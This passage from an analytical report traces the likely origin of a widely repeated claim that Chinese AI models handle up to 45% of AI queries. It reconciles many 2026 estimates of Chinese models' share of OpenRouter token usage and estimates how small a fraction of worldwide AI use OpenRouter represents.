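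DeepSeek's row went out of date just as quickly. It was based on V3.2, and the agency still described V4 as upcoming. The South Korean outlet Digital Today reported that by mid-June DeepSeek V4 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, with 4.63 trillion tokens a week, followed by MiniMax M3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. None of these three was in the April table. OpenRouter's weekly volume had by then reached 47.1 trillion tokens, more than twice the total the table implies.

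## Where the 45% figure came from

Digital Applied published a table with its "45%+" estimate. The other estimate, that Chinese models handle up to 45% of all queries to AI systems, appeared in a news item without data, so its origin has to be inferred from the few details in the text.

### The missing original

BB.LV's *До 45% запросов к ИИ-системам уже обрабатывают китайские модели* (2026), also from 17 May, is the Russian version of the item, and the English version is probably a translation of it. Both credit noworries.news. Inbox.eu reposted the English text and named no further source.

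Repeated searches in English and Russian didn't find the noworries.news article. Without the article, it's unclear whether the site calculated the 45% figure or copied it, when it published the figure, or who chose the words "up to".

Neither version names any analysts, data source, period or method. Both otherwise contain only a list of three companies, a price comparison and a remark about quality, all of which appear in an article published eleven weeks earlier.

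### The same details in February

On 27 February, ITC.ua published an article in Russian about OpenRouter's latest rankings, crediting the site Abit.ee. The article has a lot in common with BB.LV's item.

| Detail | ITC.ua, 27 February | BB.LV, 17 May |
|---|---|---|
| Companies named | MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot | MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot |
| Share | About 45% | Up to 45% |
| Whose share | The three companies' | Chinese platforms' |
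| Total | All consumption on OpenRouter | All queries to AI systems |
| Price | Claude Opus 4.6 costs about 10 to 20 times as much as MiniMax M2.5 | Chinese models cost 10 to 20 times less than those of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Quality | MiniMax M2.5 comes close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on several benchmarks | Answers are comparable to those of leading Western developers' products |

BB.LV's item even puts Zhipu before Moonshot, as ITC.ua did in its sentence with the 45%. A writer copying the names from the February ranking would have put Moonshot before Zhipu, because Moonshot's model was second and Zhipu's third.

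The price range is weaker evidence. At the prices in ITC.ua's article, Claude Opus 4.6 cost 17 times as much as MiniMax M2.5 for input and 23 times as much for output. At the prices Gülen gives, it cost 17 times as much as Zhipu's GLM-5 for input and 10 times as much for output. "10 to 20 times" fairly summarizes these four ratios, but MiniMax's next model cost almost the same as M2.5, so someone writing in April or May could have arrived at the same range independently.

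The May item most likely reused the February material. This is an inference from matching details, because no document links noworries.news to ITC.ua or Abit.ee. Other February reports also named the three companies and gave the price range. Gülen's article of 25 February did both, but its headline figure was 61%, and it gave no combined share for the three companies. The 45% therefore probably came from ITC.ua, Abit.ee or another article with the same sentence.

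### One count, two percentages

The February reports include enough numbers to test where "about 45%" might have come from. Gülen reported that OpenRouter's 24 February ranking had MiniMax M2.5 at 2.45 trillion tokens a week, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 1.21 trillion and GLM-5 at 0.78 trillion. The table lists these three alongside the 5.3 trillion for all Chinese models in the top ten, and uses the platform total of about 12.1 trillion that both Gülen and ITC.ua reported.

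| Numerator | Tokens per week | Share of the top ten (8.7 trillion) | Share of the platform (12.1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three companies' leading models | 4.44 trillion | 51% | 37% |
| All Chinese models in the top ten | 5.3 trillion | 61% | 44% |

The second row contains both percentages that circulated that week. The same 5.3 trillion tokens were 61% of the top ten's tokens and 44%, or "about 45%", of the platform's. A reader who saw the two numbers in different articles might have thought the sources disagreed or the Chinese share had changed.

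The first row does not match the report by ITC.ua, which attributed the 45% to MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot alone. On these counts, the three companies had 37% of the platform's tokens or 51% of the top ten's. Their older models might have added to the total, but they would have needed another trillion tokens to reach 45% of the platform. A writer may have divided all the Chinese models' tokens by the platform total and then credited the result to the three companies at the top of the ranking.

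The token counts are slightly inconsistent. If the three models had 4.44 trillion tokens, 0.86 trillion remain for the other Chinese models in the top ten. ITC.ua named only one other, DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked fifth and so must have had less than GLM-5's 0.78 trillion. Ullah, writing on the site Aigazine about the same 5.3 and 8.7 trillion, put GLM-5 at 0.881 trillion. That leaves 0.76 trillion for DeepSeek, which fits its rank much better. With Ullah's number, the three companies had 52% of the top ten's tokens or 38% of the platform's, still not 45%.

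### Whether the 12.1 trillion belongs to the same week

The 44% is right only if the numerator and denominator cover the same week. The numerator's date is fairly secure. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US... What’s the Reason?*, citing Hong Kong's Sing Tao Daily, reports 5.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 2.7 trillion for American ones from 16 to 22 February. A leaderboard reading from 24 February would have covered nearly the same seven days and could easily have shown 5.3 trillion.

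The 12.1 trillion figure has no such date. Gülen wrote only that weekly consumption "has reached" that level, and ITC.ua used a similar phrase. If the number is right for that week, the ten leading models had 72% of the platform's tokens. That is high compared with the weeks to 5 April and 10 May, when the models named in the rankings had about 59% and 46%. But it is possible, because MiniMax M2.5 had just tripled its volume, which would have raised the top ten's share.

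The 12.1 trillion could instead have been the previous week's total. Gülen reported that M2.5 grew 197% and GLM-5 grew 158% over the week, while Kimi K2.5 fell 20%. Together these changes added about 1.8 trillion tokens. In that case, if nothing else changed, the new total was 13.9 trillion, and the Chinese models in the top ten had 38% of it.

In either case the true Chinese share was higher than the calculated one, because the 5.3 trillion leaves out every Chinese model below tenth place. A platform-wide share in the mid-40s is plausible for that week, but deriving it from the published numbers requires an assumption about the dates.

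### A closer match for ITC.ua's percentages

ITC.ua also put MiniMax at about 25% of the platform's tokens and Kimi K2.5 at about 10%, which allows a stricter test. If the three companies together had 45%, Zhipu's share must have been about 10%. By the 24 February counts, MiniMax had 20% of the platform's tokens or 28% of the top ten's, and neither is very close to 25%.

A slightly later reading of the leaderboard fits the 45% figure better. Liao's *China AI System #4*, a newsletter on the Chinese AI industry, listed M2.5 at 2.09 trillion tokens, Kimi K2.5 at 878 billion and GLM-5 at 789 billion. The top ten models totaled 8.23 trillion.

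| Company | ITC.ua | 24 February counts, share of platform | 24 February counts, share of top ten | Liao's counts, share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | About 25% | 20% | 28% | 25% |
| Moonshot | About 10% | 10% | 14% | 11% |
| Zhipu | About 10% (implied) | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| All three | About 45% | 37% | 51% | 46% |

Only the last column is close in every row. Liao's reading probably dates from between 24 and 28 February. On 28 February, CGTN's *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026) reported that M2.5 had fallen to 1.7 trillion tokens and that Kimi K2.5 was at just over 600 billion, so Liao's counts for both models lie between the two dated readings. ITC.ua's article appeared on 27 February, and whoever calculated its percentages could have looked at the leaderboard a day or so earlier.

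If so, the 45% was the three companies' share of usage among the ten most used models, and ITC.ua (or Abit.ee before it) combined it with token counts from a few days earlier and mistakenly described it as a share of all consumption. Liao's counts for the three models add up to only 31% of 12.1 trillion tokens.

The second explanation is better than the first because it accounts for the separate percentages and applies the 45% to the same three companies as ITC.ua did. It is still a reconstruction from rounded numbers, and the unknown writer may have combined the counts differently. If the first explanation is right, "about 45%" was a reasonable minimum for all Chinese models on OpenRouter, whereas if the second is right, the figure was close to that minimum only by coincidence.

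The leaderboard changed so quickly that week partly because of free promotions. According to Gülen, the coding tool Kilo Code offered M2.5 for free for a week from 12 February, and another tool, Cline, ran a similar promotion. The model's seven-day total would have fallen as the free days dropped out of it, and it fell by 30% between the readings of 24 and 28 February. Even on OpenRouter, the 45% figure therefore reflected only a few unusual days.

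### April and May as possible sources

Digital Applied's "45%+" is the obvious alternative explanation. The agency published it in April, much closer to BB.LV's date, and anyone searching for the Chinese share of AI use in May could have found it.

However, BB.LV's three companies don't match those in either post. The six companies in Digital Applied's report of 12 April didn't include Moonshot, and the post of 1 April had no row for Zhipu. A writer who used either post would have had to add one of BB.LV's companies from another source and leave out Xiaomi, the largest in both. The agency also presented 45% as a minimum, whereas BB.LV presented it as a maximum.

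The three companies also don't fit the spring rankings. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage for Third Straight* (Lv, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported that five of the nine most used models on OpenRouter in the week before 23 March were Chinese: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM5 Turbo. Moonshot had already dropped off the list. In Codesota's data for the four weeks to mid-April, MiniMax had 9.5% of tokens and Zhipu had 6.0%, while Moonshot's share was too small to appear.

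By May, Moonshot was back near the top with Kimi K2.6, but Tencent's Hy3 Preview led the ranking. A writer with fresh data would probably have mentioned Tencent, although BB.LV may have left it out because it described its three companies as little known outside China. That description would also exclude Alibaba and perhaps Xiaomi, but not StepFun, which was second in March and is more obscure than any of the three. The choice of names therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the data came from February.

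A new calculation in May could also have produced a number in the mid-40s. Qubit's *Megváltozott, hogy mire használjuk az AI-t, és az új helyzet Kínának kedvez* (2026), a Hungarian article from 6 July, reported that the Chinese share of OpenRouter had risen from 17% to 47% in a year, while the American share had fallen from 73% to 33%. An analyst who ran the same comparison seven weeks earlier might well have found 45%. But then the order of the names and the other similarities to ITC.ua's article would have to be coincidences.

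### From tokens on OpenRouter to all queries

If the 45% did come from the February reports, its meaning changed in several steps, the first within days. Gülen wrote that Chinese models had 61% of "total token consumption" and explained only in the next paragraph that this was the total for the top ten. CGTN left the platform out of its headline and wrote of "global token usage". ITC.ua named the platform in the sentence with the 45%, but it also described OpenRouter's leaderboard as a world ranking of actual use and concluded that Chinese models now did most of the real work.

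A reader of such articles could easily take OpenRouter's total for the world's. BB.LV's item opens with the Chinese platforms' growing share of the global market and doesn't mention OpenRouter, so its readers can't correct the mistake.

The unit changed as well. ITC.ua wrote of "потребление" (consumption), by which it meant tokens. BB.LV's Russian version has "запросов", a form of the word Russian speakers use for search queries, chatbot prompts and API calls. The English version has "queries", which most readers will take to mean questions typed by people. There is a hint of how tokens came to be read as a number of uses in CGTN's article, which relayed industry observers' view that token consumption measures "how frequently models are integrated into applications".

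OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said in February that American companies used Chinese open-weight models disproportionately in agent workflows, which tend to use more tokens per request. A 45% share of tokens would therefore probably correspond to a smaller share of requests, but the February reports contain no request counts to check this against.

The third change was in which companies the 45% covered. ITC.ua gave the figure for three companies and also mentioned DeepSeek, while BB.LV gave it for Chinese platforms in general and named the three companies only as examples. If ITC.ua's figure was correct, the share for all Chinese models should have been higher than 45%.

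Well-known publications also drop such qualifications. In July, CNBC reported on the tokens that American companies used through OpenRouter. According to the passage quoted by Human Progress, Chinese models' share of those tokens had been above 30% every week since 8 February and had risen as high as 46%. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter as cost gap* mentions American companies in its opening sentence but then gives both percentages as shares of all OpenRouter traffic. That single edit changed the denominator, even though the article named its source and the platform. BB.LV's number had passed through at least one more site, and perhaps three.

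### What "up to" could mean

"Up to 45%" literally means any share from zero to 45%, so it is a different claim from "about 45%". It can refer to the highest week in a series, as with CNBC's 46%, or to the highest of several analysts' estimates. Writers also use it loosely to mean "about", which is the most likely reading if the number came from ITC.ua.

Readers would need the weekly figures and their dates to check whether 45% was the share in the best week, or the other estimates to check whether it was the highest of several. BB.LV's item provides none of these, and no one has a count of all queries to AI systems that could show whether the share was above or below 45%.

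If the claim meant that Chinese models had never had more than 45% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens, it was already false when BB.LV published it. GMT8 Press counted a 48% share for Chinese models in the week to 5 April, excluding those too small to be listed in the ranking.

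## Other shares computed from the same platform

Journalists and analysts made many other estimates of Chinese models' share from OpenRouter's data in 2026. Their results for all users range from 36% to more than 60%. Much of the spread arose because people counted different models or divided by different totals, though usage also changed during the year. Some estimates cover only usage by American companies.

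Lv reported 7.359 trillion tokens for Chinese models in the week of 16 to 22 March. *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (2026), a post on the site BestHub, put the platform's total for that week at 20.4 trillion, which makes the Chinese share 36%. *Chinese AI*, an Asia Pulse article in UK Investor Magazine, gave the same share for late April. The highest figure for all users came from the American business channel CNBC, which put the Chinese share at more than 60% in May, according to *CNBC’s Deirdre Bosa argues cheap Chinese AI could derail OpenAI* (Drecksler, 2026). In July, CNBC and Bloomberg published shares for American companies only, which Quartz (2026) and eWeek reported.

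| Period in 2026 | Source | Unit | Denominator | Users | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–22 March | Lv | Tokens | Whole platform | All | At least 36% |
| Four weeks to 14 April | Codesota | Tokens | Whole platform | All | 52% |
| Late April | UK Investor Magazine | Tokens | Whole platform | All | 36% |
| May | CNBC, via Drecksler | Not given | Not given | All | More than 60% |
| 8 February to early July | CNBC, via Quartz | Tokens | American companies' tokens | American companies | 30% to 46% |
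| July | Bloomberg, via eWeek | Tokens | American companies' tokens | American companies | About 60% |
| Summer | Sacra | Tokens | Whole platform | All | More than 50% |
| Week of 2 November | OpenRouter | Requests | All text requests | All | 47% to 59% |
| 16–22 November | Yicai Global | Tokens | Whole platform | All | At least 53% |

### Counting models and counting companies

The 36% for March is a minimum because Lv's 7.359 trillion tokens come from only the five Chinese models among the nine most used.

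Codesota's 52% comes from company totals, which also include each company's older and less popular models, so it leaves out much less traffic. The companies Codesota lists had 89% of all tokens, whereas the nine models named in the March week had only 53%.

Codesota also misdescribed its denominator. It called the total the volume of the top nine companies, but the listed shares add up to 89%, not 100%. Google's 10.15 trillion tokens were 13.3% of the total, which implies a total of about 76 trillion over the four weeks, roughly 8 trillion more than the listed companies' combined volume. The difference is probably OpenRouter's "Others" group. Excluding that group, the Chinese share would be 59%.

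In the weekly counts from Lv, BestHub and GMT8 Press, the named Chinese models had 30.2 trillion of the platform's 70.1 trillion tokens, or 43%, over the three weeks from 16 March to 5 April. This is nine percentage points below Codesota's figure for a partly overlapping period, which shows how much the share depends on whether models or companies are counted.

The 36% for late April is probably a company count too. UK Investor Magazine put major American companies at 40%, so the two groups together had 76% of tokens, more than the nine named models usually have. The late April figure should therefore be compared with Codesota's 52%, not with the 36% for March. The article listed "DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, etc", so it's unclear whether the count included Xiaomi and StepFun. If it left them out, the actual drop from 52% was smaller.

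### The weekly tallies of Chinese and American models

Global Times figures for 5 to 11 October are a good test of whether the Chinese press's weekly totals for each country include only the models named in OpenRouter's chart.

Chinese models accounted for 86.74 trillion tokens that week. The five most used models were all Chinese and had 41, 12.2, 11.5, 8.84 and 8.28 trillion tokens, or 81.82 trillion together, which leaves 4.92 trillion for all other Chinese models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was eighth with 5.02 trillion, so a single Chinese model in ninth place could account for the whole remainder. The American total of 18.97 trillion is also consistent with a count of only the top nine models, because subtracting Claude's tokens leaves 13.95 trillion, or about 7 trillion each for the models in sixth and seventh place. A complete count would have included many smaller Chinese models,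 and the Chinese total is too small for that.

The tally for the week to 5 April has a similar composition. People's Daily's *Thousand-fold surge in two years* (2026) puts the six leading models, all Chinese, at 12.27 trillion tokens. GMT8 Press gave 12.96 trillion for all the listed Chinese models. The 0.69 trillion difference is about what one more model near the bottom of the list would have had.

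Including or omitting a single model can change the direction of the reported trend. Lv put American models at 3.536 trillion tokens in the week to 22 March, up 7.3% from 3.294 trillion the week before, while *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* gave 2.954 trillion, down 10.3% from the same starting figure. Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed* (2026) suggests a reason, since it used a top nine that merged the test and official versions of Xiaomi's model. Listing the two versions separately would have left space for only three American models, and merging them would have made room for a fourth, which probably accounts for the difference of 0.58 trillion tokens.

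The next table sets the Chinese tally against the platform's total and against the two countries' combined tally.

| Week | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | American models (trillion tokens) | Platform (trillion tokens) | Chinese share of platform | Chinese share of the two tallies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–22 March | 7.36 | 3.54 | 20.4 | 36% | 68% |
| 30 March–5 April | 12.96 | 3.03 | 27 | 48% | 81% |
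| 4–10 May | 7.94 | 3.76 | 25.7 | 31% | 68% |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 | 48% | 74% |
| 5–11 October | 86.74 | 18.97 | 172 | 50% | 82% |
| 16–22 November | 111.16 | 19.21 | 210 | 53% | 85% |

The figures for May are 陳's, and those for September come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

A model's tokens enter the tally only when the model makes the chart, so the tally can grow much faster than Chinese use. In the October week, the Chinese tally rose 51% while the platform's total rose 3.6%. These growth rates imply that the tokens outside both tallies fell by about 26 trillion in a week. Some developers may have moved from older Chinese models outside the chart to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gained about 15 trillion tokens. That switch would have raised the Chinese tally without changing the Chinese share of all tokens.

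Some readers have also mistaken the tally for a share of all AI use. Asia Society's *China 5* named OpenRouter as the source of the figures, 12.96 trillion out of 27 trillion, but its headline said that Chinese models drove nearly half of the world's AI traffic.

### What changed between April and May

According to the weekly tallies, the named Chinese models' share of the platform fell from 48% in the week ending 5 April to 31% in the week ending 10 May, and their share of the two tallies fell from 81% to 68%. Comparing Digital Applied's "45%+" in April with CNBC's "more than 60%" in May would give the opposite impression, of rapid growth.

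Chinese models had led American ones for five consecutive weeks by 5 April, but they lost the lead for at least the week of 20 to 26 April. Their current run reached its 30th week on 22 November, according to Yicai Global, so it began in the week of 27 April to 3 May. Earlier counts of 20 weeks on 13 September and 14 weeks on 2 August, according to Wallstreetcn's *Over 7 Trillion! DeepSeek V4 Flash Tops Global Weekly Usage* (2026), give the same starting week. UK Investor Magazine's late April figures of 36% for Chinese models and 40% for American companies also fit a brief American lead.

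Much of the decline probably came from the free version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus. Around 8 April it processed three times as many tokens a week as the most used model in the 12 May copy of the rankings, so its traffic must have fallen by at least two thirds.

The Chinese models that took over in the rankings were new. Tencent's Hy3 Preview appeared on OpenRouter on 22 April, and the identifier of the first DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenRouter's data contains the date 23 April. Hy3 Preview, which led the ranking until 11 May, probably contributed more than V4 Flash to the start of the new run. Without its 3.37 trillion tokens a week, the Chinese total for the week to 10 May would have been about 4.6 trillion, not far above the American 3.76 trillion.

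By early June, DeepSeek V4 Flash had become the leading model and Chinese models had been ahead for six weeks, according to PulseAugur's *Chinese AI Models Lead Global API Calls for Six Weeks*. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* put the platform's volume at 47.1 trillion tokens in the week ending 15 June and 44.6 trillion in the week before, compared with 25.7 trillion in early May.

Chinese models' share of all tokens in early May is uncertain because 14 trillion tokens belonged to models outside the tallies, but the April data allow a rough estimate. If Codesota's 52% applied to the two weeks from 23 March to 5 April, about 15% of the tokens in "Others" belonged to Chinese models. Digital Applied's table implies about 28% for the second of those weeks. Applying these fractions to the week to 10 May gives Chinese models between 39% and 46% of all tokens. The true share may have been higher,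 since some of the Chinese models popular in April had probably dropped into "Others" by then. BB.LV's 45% falls within this range, but its details suggest that the data are from February.

### CNBC's "more than 60%"

If the 60% for May refers to all tokens on OpenRouter, it is hard to reconcile with that estimate, because Chinese models would have needed more than half of the tokens in "Others", about twice the highest fraction estimated for April. The 60% fits the named models much better, since Chinese models had 68% of the named models' tokens in the week to 10 May.

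The accounts of CNBC's report don't settle the question, because they give no denominator. Drecksler wrote that Chinese models had grown from roughly 1% of usage on OpenRouter in 2024 to more than 60% in May, and GMT8 Press' *OpenAI and Anthropic face valuation test on the eve of going public* gave the same comparison. CNBC may have had unpublished data, as its July report quoted an OpenRouter analyst. But if it took the 60% from the public chart, the comparison with 2024 is unsound, because the 1% very probably refers to all tokens.

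Minevich (2026) wrote in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* on 21 August that Chinese models carried more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, which he put at over 20 trillion tokens a week. The platform had passed twice that volume in June. The 60% may still have been right in August, but since the total was out of date, the percentage probably was too.

Sacra's summer figure of more than 50% seems low given its own numbers. It gave daily volumes of 3 trillion tokens for DeepSeek, 1.8 trillion for Tencent, 760 billion for Xiaomi and 570 billion for Z.ai, a total of 6.1 trillion. OpenRouter processed about 250 trillion tokens a month, or 8.3 trillion a day, so these four companies had 74%. If their daily volumes came from mid-August, when OpenRouter reported more than 10 trillion tokens a day, their share was at most 61%. Sacra's "50%+" is correct in either case, but like Digital Applied's "45%+",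 it gives only a lower bound.

### The effect of free models

Free models account for some of the largest changes in these shares. Alibaba launched Qwen3.6 Plus on Thursday 2 April, and by Sunday its free version had processed 4.6 trillion tokens, according to CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). Total usage on the platform grew by only about 4.3 trillion tokens that week.

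The effect on the Chinese share depends on what developers would have done without the free model.

| Assumption about the 4.6 trillion free tokens | Named Chinese models' share, week to 5 April |
|---|---|
| Developers would have used other named Chinese models | 48% |
| Developers would not have done the work | 37% |
| Developers would have used models from other countries | 31% |

Analysts who exclude free models make the middle assumption, perhaps without noticing. It is reasonable for experiments that nobody would pay for, but less so for coding tools, whose users would probably have chosen another cheap model. Also excluding the free Qwen3.6 Plus Preview, which accounts for 1.64 trillion tokens, lowers the share to 32%.

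The Chinese tally rose from 4.69 trillion to 7.36 trillion tokens in the week to 22 March, and the Chinese share of the platform rose from 28% to 36%. Xiaomi began offering MiMo-V2-Pro for free on 18 March, the day it revealed that the model was Hunter Alpha. The previous week's tally probably excluded Hunter Alpha. If so, some of the 57% increase was existing traffic newly counted as Chinese.

Tencent's July promotion was even larger. The 85% fall after the company withdrew the free version of Hy3 implies that it processed about 11.7 trillion tokens the week before, equal to a quarter of the platform's volume in mid-June. Chinese models kept their lead after the withdrawal, partly because developers also used the paid version heavily.

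Excluding free models doesn't always make the Chinese share smaller, because American companies offer free models too. Sinolytics, a consultancy that follows China, attributed a weekly increase of about 150% in token volume to free access to both Hy3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Nemotron 3 Ultra was the only model labelled as free in OpenRouter's monthly top ten from November, and excluding it would raise the Chinese share of the top ten's tokens from 83% to nearly 87%.

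### American companies only

CNBC's July figures cover only tokens used by American companies. The Chinese share of these was above 30% in every week from 8 February and peaked at 46%. It averaged 11% over the previous 12 months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025, a figure Human Progress also quoted.

American companies seem to have adopted Chinese models later than other users did. In spring 2025, Chinese models had about 15% of all tokens in Codesota's data, but only around a third of that share among American companies. A smaller difference remained a year later. If American companies accounted for 40% of OpenRouter's tokens in the four weeks to mid-April, then even if Chinese models had 46% of those, they would have needed 56% of everyone else's tokens to reach Codesota's overall 52%.

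The figures for July are higher and don't fit this pattern. eWeek reported Bloomberg's estimate of roughly 60% for American companies and credited the finance site GuruFocus with an estimate of 63% for the first week of July. Qubit's figure for all users, published on 6 July, was 47%. Together, these figures would mean that American companies had overtaken other users in adopting Chinese models. They would also mean a jump of 17 points from CNBC's peak, within days if CNBC's data ran until its article appeared.

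The dates make it hard to attribute the jump to Tencent's promotion. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* dates the open release of Hy3 to 6 July, near the end of GuruFocus' week. CNBC's data may have ended earlier than its article suggests, or the publications may have used different definitions of an American company.

The articles that report these estimates don't explain how OpenRouter identifies American companies. Billing addresses would be the simplest basis, but using them would count all of a San Francisco start-up's tokens as American even if most of its customers were in India. It could also leave out American employees who pay for their own accounts. OpenRouter's public dataset doesn't include customers' locations, so outsiders can't recalculate the American share as they can the overall share.

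Global Times, citing CNBC, put the Chinese share of OpenRouter use in February at 6% to 13%, which is too low to match any of these counts. Chinese models had 5.16 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 February, on a platform that processed roughly 12 trillion a week. The 6% to 13% may be a share of spending or come from an earlier period.

### Dates, denominators and populations

The choice of denominator affects the Chinese share the most. In the six weeks in the table of tallies, dividing by the two countries' combined tally instead of the platform's total raises the share by 26 to 37 percentage points. Counting companies instead of named models adds about nine points in the spring data.

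The date matters almost as much. Across the same six weeks, the named Chinese models' share of the platform ranged from 31% in early May to 53% in late November, a difference of 22 points. Between early April and early May alone, it fell 17 points. The effect of limiting the count to American companies is harder to measure. It was about ten points in spring 2025 and probably at least six in spring 2026, and it may have reversed in the July estimates.

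The 36% for March and CNBC's "more than 60%" for May could differ only because they use different denominators. In the week to 22 March, Chinese models had 36% of the platform's tokens and 68% of the two tallies combined. In the week to 10 May, those shares were 31% and 68%.

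## How much of the world's AI use passes through OpenRouter

OpenRouter processed about 25 trillion tokens a week in May 2026, probably around 1% of the tokens language models processed worldwide. Even a perfect count of Chinese models' share on the platform would therefore leave their worldwide share almost entirely unknown. Estimates for the rest have to rely on company announcements and a Chinese government statistic, which count different things.

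### Published totals for spring 2026

OpenRouter's weekly volume averages 3.6 trillion tokens a day. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported that Google processed more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month, or about 107 trillion a day, thirty times OpenRouter's volume. This total covers Google's products in general, including the AI summaries in search results, which have over 2.5 billion monthly users, and the Gemini app, which has over 900 million. Google's APIs processed about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, which is a quarter of the total if the total includes them. Google's internal AI developer tools processed more than 3 trillion tokens a day, almost as many as all of OpenRouter's customers used.

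OpenAI (2026) reported on 31 March that its APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 22 trillion a day. It gave no token count for ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users at the time. Every 10,000 tokens a day per weekly user would add 9 trillion to OpenAI's daily total.

There are no comparable figures from spring 2026 for Microsoft or ByteDance. Microsoft's best-known figure, a record month of 50 trillion tokens on its Azure cloud, dates from 2025. That year, the AI newsletter Interconnects estimated that ChatGPT processed more tokens than Azure but fewer than Google, and put ByteDance and Baidu at about 1 trillion a day. Those estimates are too old to use for May 2026.

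ByteDance's use inside China should be included in the total from China's National Data Administration. According to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026), the country's daily volume was 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 and had passed 140 trillion by late March. The 21.1 quadrillion total averages 58 trillion a day, which is consistent with daily volume growing to 100 trillion by December. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) put the daily volume at over 500 trillion as of June.

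The volume for May was therefore between 140 and 500 trillion tokens a day. If it grew at a constant rate, it was roughly 300 trillion a day in mid-May.

Growth of more than threefold in three months is large, but use of Google's internal developer tools grew faster, from half a trillion tokens a day in March to over 3 trillion in May. China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026) also put daily use at several hundred trillion tokens in July. In EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026), a Tencent executive gave a figure of more than 500 trillion for July, though he may have repeated the official number. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, noted that there were no independent data to verify the March figures.

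| Total | What it covers | Date in 2026 | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Developers' requests through the router | May | 3.6 trillion |
| Google, all products | Search, apps and other products | May | 107 trillion |
| Google, APIs | Developers' requests to Google's models | May | 27 trillion |
| Google, developer tools | Internal use | May | Over 3 trillion |
| OpenAI, APIs | Developers' requests, without ChatGPT | March | 22 trillion |
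| China, official | Token calls in the country, scope not explained | March | Over 140 trillion |
| China, official | Same | June | Over 500 trillion |

### Why the totals don't add up to a world total

Some of these totals overlap, because a request sent through OpenRouter to a Google model appears in OpenRouter's count and probably in Google's too. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) gives an idea of the overlap's size by breaking down OpenRouter's traffic by the company that runs the model. In late November, OpenAI handled 1.67 trillion of OpenRouter's tokens a day, equal to 8% of OpenAI's own API volume in March. DeepSeek and Tencent together handled 10.75 trillion a day. China's official total may also include such tokens if it counts calls from abroad.

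Gaps in the table are a bigger problem than overlaps. It has no figures for ChatGPT, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta, or for companies that run models on their own machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's growth, argues that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so adding up the large developers would miss a lot even if they all published totals. The figures also have different dates, and Pichai did not specify whether Google's total includes tokens from images and video.

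Still, a partial sum gives a useful minimum. Google's products, OpenAI's APIs and China's March figure add up to 268 trillion tokens a day. The overlap between these three should be small, and the usage measured by both March figures had probably grown by May. The minimum is only as reliable as the Chinese statistic, which makes up half of it.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in May that the world total was 5.6 quadrillion tokens a month, or 187 trillion a day, according to I/O Fund, a research site for investors. I/O Fund itself put the current rate at 11 quadrillion a month, about twice as much. Goldman's estimate is lower than the partial sum, so either the bank left out some traffic or used a narrower definition, or the Chinese statistic is too high.

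The larger totals are possible given the world's supply of computer chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the chips available in late 2025 could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, or 43 trillion to 1,700 trillion a day, depending on the length of the requests. If models worldwide wrote 6% of their tokens and read the rest, as on OpenRouter, they would write only 38 trillion of 628 trillion tokens a day (the partial sum with China's June figure), which is below the low end of that range. Chat applications probably write a larger fraction, but the upper end of the range is high enough to allow for that.

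### OpenRouter's fraction

| Assumed world total | Tokens per day | OpenRouter's fraction in May |
|---|---|---|
| Google alone | 107 trillion | 3.3% |
| Goldman Sachs | 187 trillion | 1.9% |
| Partial sum, China at its March level | 268 trillion | 1.3% |
| I/O Fund | 367 trillion | 1.0% |
| Partial sum, China at its June level | 628 trillion | 0.6% |

The first row is an upper limit, since the world total can't be smaller than Google's. OpenRouter's share was most likely between 0.5% and 2%. With China at roughly 300 trillion tokens a day, OpenRouter's share of the partial sum is 0.8%, and including ChatGPT and the other missing services would lower it further.

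The most common guess is that 1% to 2% of the world's AI use passes through OpenRouter. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology show from 18 February, gives this figure without a method. OpenRouter was processing about 1.7 trillion tokens a day then, so a 2% share would imply a world total of 86 trillion, less than China's official volume alone. A 1% share would imply 173 trillion and leave between 33 and 73 trillion for the rest of the world, which seems low given how much Google was processing by May. The guess was probably a little high for February, unless it left out China. It fits May better, but only if China's volume was still near its March level.

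UK Investor Magazine estimated, also without giving a method, that all routers together carry less than 10% of the world's tokens. This is almost certainly true, because to reach a tenth of the partial sum, routers would have had to carry 27 trillion tokens a day, more than seven times OpenRouter's volume.

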